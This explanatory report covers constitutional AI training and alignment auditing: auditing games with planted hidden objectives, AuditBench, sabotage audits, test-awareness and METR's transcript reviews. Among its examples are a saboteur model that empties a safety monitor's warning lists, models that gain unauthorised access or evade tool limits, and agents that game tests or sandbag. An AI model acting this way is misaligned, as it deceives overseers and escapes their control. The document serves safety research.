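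The second phase uses comparisons instead of critiques.

1. The newly trained model writes two answers to the same question. Suppose that answer A explains that theft is illegal and mentions food banks, while answer B only scolds the person who asked.
2. A feedback model reads the question, both answers and one principle. For example, the principle might ask which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
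3. The feedback model's probabilities become the label. If it gives A 80% and B 20%, the label records those numbers, not just a win for A.
4. A preference model learns from these labels, together with human comparisons of how helpful answers are.
5. In reinforcement learning, the assistant answers many more prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

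Each phase had 16 principles. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model generated the rest. With four revisions per prompt, the first phase produced about 731,000 revised answers. Reading them at one minute each would take a person almost six years of 40-hour weeks. The second phase used one AI comparison per prompt and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

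### What the training achieved

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of revision by scoring the answers with preference models trained on human labels. Harmlessness rose with each revision, while helpfulness fell. They also read samples and found that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness score.

The critiques were often wrong. In the grocery example, the model's second critique was that the answer was perfect, but the model reworded it anyway. In the fourth critique, the model treated the person asking as a young child who might find talk of the law too intense, and its revision no longer mentioned that theft is illegal.

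Bai and colleagues also told models to revise their answers without criticising them first. Small models did worse without the critique, but leaving it out made no noticeable difference for large models, probably because the instruction to revise was enough. A critique may therefore be a poor explanation of why an answer improved.

After the first phase, the model was still more harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. After the second, crowdworkers judged it less harmful than that model. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the other model often gave stock refusals.

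However, the comparison may have favoured the new method. Workers had produced the human labels by choosing the less harmful answer, which probably rewarded evasion. For the final test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection when two answers were equally harmless. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the change in instructions rather than from AI labels being better than human ones.

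In a separate test, the researchers measured how well models could identify the better of two answers. They used 438 pairs that they had written and ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models were right well over 90% of the time on 221 older pairs, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Large models did significantly better when they reasoned step by step before choosing. The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters, and the trend suggested that larger ones would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

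With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The preference model had presumably scored such phrases highly, so the assistant learned to produce them whether or not they helped.

### What the critic doesn't check

Constitutional AI uses a critic to check individual answers that a model produces during training. If the critic finds no fault, it has approved only that answer to that prompt. The method doesn't check the answers that users receive after training ends.

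The critic also doesn't search for prompts on which the trained policy fails. People trying to bait earlier models wrote many of the prompts, and a model wrote the others from examples. The collection is broad, but the critic doesn't adapt it to the policy's weaknesses, whereas the opponent that found KataGo's ring trap did adapt its play. The critic isn't rewarded for exposing faults either, unlike an opposing AI in a debate.

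The model doesn't check any answer against the whole constitution. In the first phase, it revises each answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles picked at random, so a particular principle has only a 23% chance of being used. In the second phase, a model compares each pair of answers using a single principle. Many of the principles overlap, so general harms still come up often, but a principle about an unusual harm might not be picked for the few prompts where it matters.

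People can read the principles and a sample of the critiques, but they don't review each verdict. Crowdworkers also compared the finished models in conversation. Bai and colleagues warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't thoroughly tested or observed.

If the critic stops finding faults, a developer has learned only that the model's answers to these prompts pass the critic's checks, which doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

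### Rules for classifiers and for reasoning

Anthropic later used written rules to train *constitutional classifiers*, which screen users' requests and a model's answers and can block harmful ones. People first describe which content is allowed and which is forbidden. The rules might allow an explanation of how shops prevent theft but forbid instructions for defeating security tags. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, and the classifiers learn to tell them apart.

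This protects users even if the main model's training has failed. But the classifiers may miss a request unlike anything in the generated examples, much as the Blocker failed in a corner of Road Runner that its training data barely covered.

A model can also apply the rules directly. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a language model reads a full rule document for each category of harm whenever it labels a conversation. The document on harassment has more than 300 lines. Each rule settles at least one borderline case that the other rules would leave undecided.

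OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, from 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The model produces examples with the rules in its prompt, and a second model that also has the rules selects good ones. Training on these examples with the rules removed teaches the model to recall the rules. When someone asks how to steal groceries, the model might recall a rule against helping with crimes and decline. A person can see which rule it cited, although the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer.

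### From a list to 84 pages

The 2022 constitution has fewer than 350 words (*Living constitutions*, 2026). The version Anthropic published in January 2026 has 84 pages (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). That version, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models among its contributors. Anthropic uses it to generate training data and to rank answers (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026), so it still has much the same roles in training as the original list of principles.

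The new text mostly explains reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why people want certain behaviour to use good judgement in new situations. The company accepts that firm rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few "hard constraints", such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

These hard constraints are fairly close to safety properties. Much of the rest is too broad to serve as a specification, because two careful readers could disagree about whether an answer shows good judgement.

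The text can still help people interpret a failure. Amanda Askell, its primary author, told Lawfare that without the text, outsiders can't always tell whether a developer intended a model's bad behaviour or made a mistake in training. Anthropic acknowledges on its *Claude’s Constitution* web page that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

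### Whether models follow the text

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on following the constitution. An online summary, *Constitutional Adherence*, describes the test. An investigator model is briefed on 40 parts of the constitution where the guidance differs from what a generally well-behaved model would do, then constructs scenarios that force a choice between the two. The conversations are scored from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Unlike the critic in training, the investigator looks for situations where the model might fail. But Anthropic wrote the constitution, trained the model and designed the test, so outside checks are also important.

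*SpecEval* (2025) used AI judges to test whether models from several companies followed the guidelines their own developers had published. It found a gap of nearly 20% between companies in how reliably their models complied.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, turned Claude's constitution, OpenAI's Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour) and nine other documents into separate rules. They wrote four prompts for each rule they tested: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model. Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer broke the rule. The table shows results for mandatory rules, which use words such as "must".

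| Model | Text | Prompts on which the model broke a mandatory rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude's constitution | 0 of 88 |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude's constitution | 3 of 87 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's Model Spec | 58 of 160 |
| The two Claude models | OpenAI's Model Spec | 19.1% and 19.5% |

GPT-4o did worse on OpenAI's rules than two of Anthropic's Claude models. But the version of GPT-4o that Rhodes and Singer tested is 16 months older than this version of the Model Spec, so OpenAI couldn't have trained it on the text. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-5.5, which came out after the text, broke mandatory rules 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22.0% and 23.2% for the two Claude models.

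These rates may be too high because turning a long text into separate rules often removed qualifications. Some answers may have broken the shortened rule while complying with the original text.

Claude Haiku's lack of violations in 88 prompts is also limited evidence. If the prompts were independent, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below about 3.4%, but they weren't, because they covered only 22 rules, with four prompts each. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules, nearly all from the two companies' texts, because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. They expect models to follow these rules especially reliably, but these are some of the most important rules to test in a safety check.

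### Vague and conflicting principles

A model can't reliably follow written principles that give no clear answer. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps by generating more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Following the instruction conflicts with giving the company good business advice.

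Twelve models answered the requests, and most of them gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 of the requests. Zhang and colleagues then had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five failed the check on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, and on 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may conflict, and reading some of these cases confirmed that they did.

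Any two judges also gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the principles differently. A training signal from one judge would depend on that judge's interpretation as well as on the text.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reported more encouraging results when it tested whether a constitution determines the answers to multiple-choice questions written about it. On a sample of 240 questions, one model chose the intended answer 94.2% of the time without seeing the constitution and 98.3% of the time with it. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, because they deliberately looked for conflicts, while a multiple-choice question needs to have one best answer. A constitution may be clear in ordinary cases but not settle the hard ones.

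More detailed principles can settle more cases, as in the 300-line document on harassment. But one of the original advantages of constitutional AI was that people could read the principles quickly.

### Errors that the critic shares with the model

In the published examples, the same model wrote the answer, the critique and the revision. If it had wrongly learned from its training data that two cleaning products are safe to mix, it might recommend mixing them and then find nothing to criticise. The constitution wouldn't help, because the principle "avoid harmful advice" doesn't specify which products are dangerous together.

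Adding critics helps less when they share the model's errors. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and a critic misses one harmful answer in ten, one answer in 1,000 is harmful and gets through, provided the critic's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes. With four such critics whose misses are also unrelated to each other, the figure falls to one in a million. But if half of the harmful answers come from false information that all the critics have also learned, at least one answer in 200 is harmful and gets through, however many critics there are.

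Copies of a model don't share every error, however. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a critic that was a copy of the proposer still helped some judges reject wrong solutions. When asked to look for problems, a model may also find one that it ignored while answering, as in the grocery example.

Using a critic from another company may help. Rhodes and Singer had models from Google and OpenAI rescore some of the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 had judged. The models' overall scores, on a 0-to-1 scale, varied by up to 0.22 between judges, but their ranking hardly changed. Rhodes and Singer found little sign that the Claude judge favoured Claude models, whose scores shifted by at most 0.045 relative to the others. *SpecEval* also found that averaging over judges from three companies gave results similar to those from each company's own judge.

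This is good evidence against strong favouritism, but it doesn't rule out shared errors. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so all three judges might approve the same bad advice. Someone would have to compare their verdicts with an outside source, such as a chemist's assessment or a laboratory test, to detect that. Human reviewers could do this for a sample of answers, but a small random sample will probably contain few or no examples of a rare error.

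### Who chooses the principles

Bai and colleagues chose their principles for research in a way they called "fairly ad hoc", and thought a larger group should rewrite them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes Anthropic's text as a private constitution. One company decides what counts as harm for a model that millions of people use, and the critic applies that decision to more answers than people can review.

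Anthropic asked for outside opinions on the 2026 text and received feedback from philosophers, legal scholars, AI researchers and two Catholic priests, among others, according to W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*. Askell told the magazine that she hopes to consult people from the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States, and then people in other countries. As an example, she said that when a user is grieving, Claude may not mention religion unless the user does, although many religious people would find it helpful.

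Feedback of this kind can reveal gaps in the constitution, but Anthropic still decides what to change. *Living constitutions* proposes that the public help develop the text. This could make the choice of principles more legitimate, though a text that many groups must accept might also be vaguer.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi more modestly proposes that Anthropic commit to consulting at least Askell and the latest Claude Opus about any change, and to disclosing when it overrides either of them. Disclosure would help outsiders follow disputes about the text. Claude's approval would be weaker evidence that a change is sound, because Anthropic trained Claude on earlier versions of the same document.

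## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Kaur's method for judging how much a failed search proves depends on testing the searcher on systems with known flaws. An *auditing game* is a test of this kind for language models. One group of researchers trains an unwanted behaviour into a model, and auditors try to find it without knowing what it is.

### A model that puts chocolate in sushi

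Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game of this kind for Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted the general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even when the rating is clearly wrong. Reward models, such as the preference model in constitutional AI, score answers during training.

They built the model as follows:

1. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette.
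2. They generated documents that presented these errors as real, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them.
3. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors.
4. They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.
5. They tested it on the other five errors, and on new ones that they introduced only during the test. The model exploited these too.

The last step is important because the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model believes reward models score them highly. A model that had only learned 47 of them as separate habits would not be expected to show the other five. Marks and colleagues could therefore be fairly confident about what they had planted.

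### What the four teams found

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three of them could look through a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked the team to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data answered correctly.

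Auditors who talked to the model saw many odd behaviours, but the conversations did not explain them. The model put chocolate in a sushi recipe, and when an auditor asked why, it replied that chocolate adds depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Auditors learned more by *prefilling*, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. When they started what looked like private notes, the model's continuation sometimes included a reminder not to mention reward models. The model also gave hints when auditors had it write both sides of a conversation, because it had been trained to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant.

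The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents about reward-model errors. A researcher on the fastest team found them in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable topics. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of these features responded most strongly to the documents about reward models.

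Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's sentence turned up the same documents just as well. This cast doubt on the first impression that the autoencoder was reading knowledge the model was holding back. The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the auditor started from the strange behaviour. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes, whereas the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. Hubinger's version of debate would need this kind of repeatable experiment.

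Access to training data may explain the difference in the teams' audit results, but only one team lacked the data, so the difference could also be due to the people in that team. Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

### AI systems as auditors

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI auditor can repeat a game without remembering earlier attempts, so researchers can measure its success rate over many runs. Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic built three such auditors, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

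The first, an investigator, could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools (also called transparency tools). In one case, an interpretability tool led it to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the model. In the game with the reward-model objective, a single investigator found the answer in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

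Pooling can help a lot even if no investigator improves. If four independent runs each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed 43% of the time. However, whoever pools the results still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Both success rates may also be somewhat inflated, because Bricken and colleagues used the same game to develop the investigator and to test it.

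The second auditor takes a description of a behaviour and builds a test of how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Such a test is useful for measuring a fault that somebody already suspects. The third auditor, a red-teaming agent, looks for faults that nobody has named. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and picks out the worrying ones for a person to read. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% and 93%.

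Kaur's calculation converts these detection rates into how much a clean audit lowers the odds of a fault. If an auditor finds 70% of faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean result divides the odds by about 3.3. At a 42% detection rate it divides them by 1.7, and for a single investigator by only 1.15, which barely justifies running the audit.

The agents also found behaviours that nobody had planted. When Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4, the red-teaming agent found what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards spiritual themes. The state is harmless compared with sabotage, but its discovery is some evidence that success in the games carries over to real models.

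### AuditBench

A single game can't show which tools work on other models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, while treating everyone else normally. A third is "solving" an impossible programming problem by writing the expected test results into the program.

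Two of the four versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and the other two learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method on one version of each kind and a stronger method on the other.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor tested each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows some of the average success rates.

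| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering a user. A helper model writes many different prompts for a chosen technique, runs them and returns the results. Petri is an open-source auditing agent from Anthropic that turns a short instruction into a long simulated conversation. Steering shifts the network's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers.

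The techniques in the three best rows are the same ones that did not help the auditor when it had no helper. It used them badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the auditor never used it.

Some tools made the auditor worse. A model steered towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads. Petri's summaries helped the auditor notice models that agreed with users too readily, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 without the summaries. But they distracted it from excessive concern for animal welfare, an easier case that it spotted in 60 of 64 runs by chatting with the model and in only 37 with the summaries. Auditors given the summaries questioned the model about a third as often. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so they were a poor match for many of the 14 behaviours.

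The auditor also sometimes failed despite having the right evidence. For the models that wrote test results into their programs, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming contests. After seeing these features, the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code but never gave the model an impossible problem. Participants in the temporal logic experiments similarly had difficulty thinking of what to check, although a suspicion about a rule is easy to check once someone has it.

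Interpretability tools helped with some models. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the version easiest to audit, chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, and adding the autoencoder raised the count to 8. Text completion with a helper revealed it in 15, without any access to the network's internals.

The auditor's success rate varied most with how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training, and on these models no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

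This makes it hard to say how much a clean audit should lower the odds of a fault. On the easiest group, the best tool found the behaviour 86.6% of the time, so by Kaur's method a clean result would divide the odds by about 7.5. At the average detection rate for the hardest group, it would divide them by 1.3, and nobody knows which group a new commercial model resembles more.

These success rates are also generous because a run counts as a success if one of the ten guesses is right. In a real audit, somebody would have to follow up the other nine. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor wrongly flags harmless models (the false-positive rate).

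### Three saboteurs and two ordinary models

Anthropic uses Claude to write research code and monitor other AI systems, so a model that tried to sabotage this work would have many chances. For a test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide from auditors. The test also included two harmless models that had no sabotage training.

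Petri then audited all five models with the settings Anthropic uses before releasing a model. It produced about 2,100 transcripts per model (records of what the model read, wrote and did) from about 700 different instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

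In one of the transcripts that exposed a saboteur, a user asks for help with a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory and crashing. The model replaces the monitor's lists of warning signs with empty lists and reports that it has fixed the problem. This stops the crashes but leaves the monitor unable to detect anything. A reader who knows some programming can confirm this in a minute by looking at the edit.

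The audit would have caught only one of the three models that had learned sabotage if Bowman had not read the transcripts with the highest scores. Petri's overall report and average scores clearly identified the model with the most blatant sabotage, but not the other two. The automatic summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage by those two, but this evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of summaries. For example, if five transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.02, which nobody would notice.

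The result also depends on the models used for comparison. The two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released Claude models, and one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues think the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as released ones. In that respect, the test was harder than a real audit.

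In other respects the auditor's task was easier. The saboteurs had been trained to sabotage only Anthropic's work, but they sometimes sabotaged unrelated coding tasks too, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. They also acted openly. If a model instead did slightly poor work that looked like honest mistakes, no single transcript might prove sabotage. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do well.

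Five models is also a very small sample. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, three detections out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The absence of false alarms on two harmless models only limits the false-positive rate to below 78% at the same confidence level.

### Audits before release

Anthropic now audits its new models in this way before it releases them, and publishes results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary, describes how the company audited each model it tested for one such report. An investigator model held 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 human-written scenarios. It could write the tested model's instructions, play the user, invent tool results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scored the tested model's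 behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions of safety, honesty and character.

The 3/n rule can't be used here to infer a failure rate below 0.13% from 2,300 clean sessions, because the sessions are neither random nor typical. The scenarios and the investigator are meant to provoke bad behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues note that scores from such audits are useful for comparing models but have no absolute meaning.

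People still read some of the transcripts. When Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models in 2025, its staff assessed the thousands of resulting conversations by using summaries written by Claude and reviewing transcripts themselves. They were somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every OpenAI model they tested except o3. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI also uses automated tests alongside expert reviews, and that Google DeepMind uses them alongside specialist teams who attack its models by hand. Much of this testing takes place inside the companies that build the models.

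Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 presents the audit as one source of evidence, alongside a review of training data, reports from people who used the model before release, interpretability experiments and tests by outside groups. Anthropic judged the model well aligned overall, meaning that it mostly behaves as its developers intend. It also found that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking for permission and had become better at finishing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

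Good audit results have not ruled out risk. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on the behavioural audit. The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Staff found these incidents by reviewing test records. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing such incidents. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low".

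Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. One of the four is based on the company's assessment of the models' alignment. The company separately considers faults that appear only in particular contexts, and accepts that some of these may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The three saboteurs had a fault of this kind, since they behaved normally in most work unrelated to Anthropic.

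### Models that suspect a test

An auditor can simulate a company's computer system, but a model may detect the simulation. If it behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the audit will make it look safer than it is.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated the behavioural audit. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, while other tests changed little. The model's real behaviour may therefore be a little worse than it appeared in the ordinary audit.

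Models may be getting more likely to suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, on 9 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they expressed suspicion of being tested in their outputs more often than any other recent Claude model. In a separate test, Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, though some of this improvement could come from the model recognising the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict, and it also relies on monitoring during training, outside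 testers and interpretability research.

Counting how often a model mentions a test misses cases where it suspects one but doesn't say so. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a measure that doesn't depend on such statements. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong transcript. If the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%.

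Kissane and colleagues tested coding tasks in which a program has to pass an impossible test and the user has forbidden changes to the test. When Petri generated the surrounding files and instructions, as it normally does, the realism win rate was only 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when they gave Petri real material to work from, including system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool descriptions and whole codebases.

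The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible test. The model might behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. Or it might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real, and at 32.8% the judge could still identify most of the audits. Kissane and colleagues raise the second possibility and regard the result as preliminary.

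Real materials helped much less when the situation was implausible. In one scenario, a model learns that someone is about to shut it down, and it has a chance to prevent this. With the real materials, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. This is a problem for auditors, because they most need to know how a model behaves in the situations that look most like tests.

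### Planted faults and natural ones

The main objection to auditing games is that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that models develop on their own. Brief extra training on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of the network, and interpretability tools can sometimes detect the change. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed more gradually during ordinary training.

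This problem is especially clear in Marks and colleagues' game, because the training data contained documents that all but stated the answer. A commenter on the study pointed out that a model might instead acquire a hidden objective through reinforcement learning, leaving no such documents for auditors to find. The researchers agreed that the documents were plausibly quite important for all the techniques they tried, including the one in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation.

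Audits are also harder when the planted behaviour is concealed. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a game by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to plant faults that no practical test can detect.

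Planted faults can be harder to find than natural ones. The models in AuditBench were trained not to confess, while many natural faults are probably easy to find for anyone who happens to ask the right question. AuditBench also shows that researchers can make the same behaviour much harder to find by planting it differently, so they can at least study how audits perform as the task gets harder. If an auditor misses most planted faults, there is little reason to think it is good at finding natural ones.

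A bigger concern may be that natural faults differ in kind from planted ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several that the company noticed in Claude. In some cases, the model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic reports that the effects were minimal. In these cases, the model seems to have treated restrictions as obstacles to finishing its task rather than pursued a secret objective. Of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench, only the one about impossible programming problems closely resembles them.

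Developers could test auditors by giving them a model with a natural fault that the developers have already confirmed but the auditors haven't heard about. This would avoid the traces that planting leaves. The success rate would still be too optimistic, because the test cases would include only faults that somebody had already found.

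## AI reviewers reading the records of AI agents

Someone who reads the records of finished tests doesn't have to provoke bad behaviour, as an auditor does, because the evidence is already in the records. Anthropic's staff found the three break-ins this way. But there are often too many records for people to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes automated tests that produce thousands of transcripts, many dozens of pages long. One case study covered 6,390 transcripts, which would take one person about three years of 40-hour weeks to read at an hour each.

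AI companies use AI models to read their agents' transcripts. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), a model at OpenAI reviews about 99.9% of the traffic from the company's internal coding agents, roughly half an hour after the work is done. At Anthropic, several layers of automatic review leave people with about thirty summaries a week to read.

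The value of an AI review depends on how much misconduct the reviewer misses and how many harmless transcripts it flags. To measure either, researchers need transcripts that people have labelled.

### METR's labelled transcripts

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, published a collection of this kind, *MALT*, in October 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

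METR found 103 cases in which a model engaged in reward hacking without anyone prompting it to. It identified them through suspicious scores, keyword searches and automatic classifiers, then confirmed each one by hand. In one case, a model had to speed up a program that trains another model. Instead, it made the program skip the training and return the original model unchanged.

METR also wanted examples of sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability or deliberately does a task badly. It found no severe natural cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to behave this way. The model's written reasoning often revealed the instruction, in phrases such as "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task". METR had another model change such phrases to "Since I want to sabotage this task". It put every transcript through the same editing process so that traces of editing wouldn't show which ones were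 bad. This produced most of the collection's 1,505 prompted examples.

People checked 1,014 harmless transcripts. METR assumes that another 8,229 are harmless but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong, so it tested AI reviewers only on transcripts that people had checked.

### A score from 0 to 10

The first reviewers worked in a simple way:

1. Software splits a transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages in each, so that the reviewer knows what the task was.
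2. The reviewer looks for either reward hacking or sandbagging, and gives a score from 0 to 10 with a reason.
3. People choose a threshold and read the transcripts that score above it.

A lower score threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless transcripts. The AUROC is one measure of how well a reviewer separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reviewer gets 1. METR's best reviewers reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

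METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

The sandbagging figure probably overstates how well reviewers can detect sandbagging, because many of the models had written that they wanted to fail. When METR hid the models' reasoning, reviewers got worse at detecting sandbagging. Hiding it made little difference to detecting reward hacking, probably because the cheating also appears in the agent's code, though METR had few cases to test this on. Rewriting the reasoning to be vaguer, or to switch between languages, had little effect on detecting either behaviour.

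METR advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging, because a model that sandbagged without writing about it might look just like a weaker model.

Reviewers also missed some obvious cases. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. It described this in a code comment as a "performance trick". The reviewer, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers. A programmer could see the problem by reading three lines of code, but nobody would look at this transcript if people read only those with high scores.

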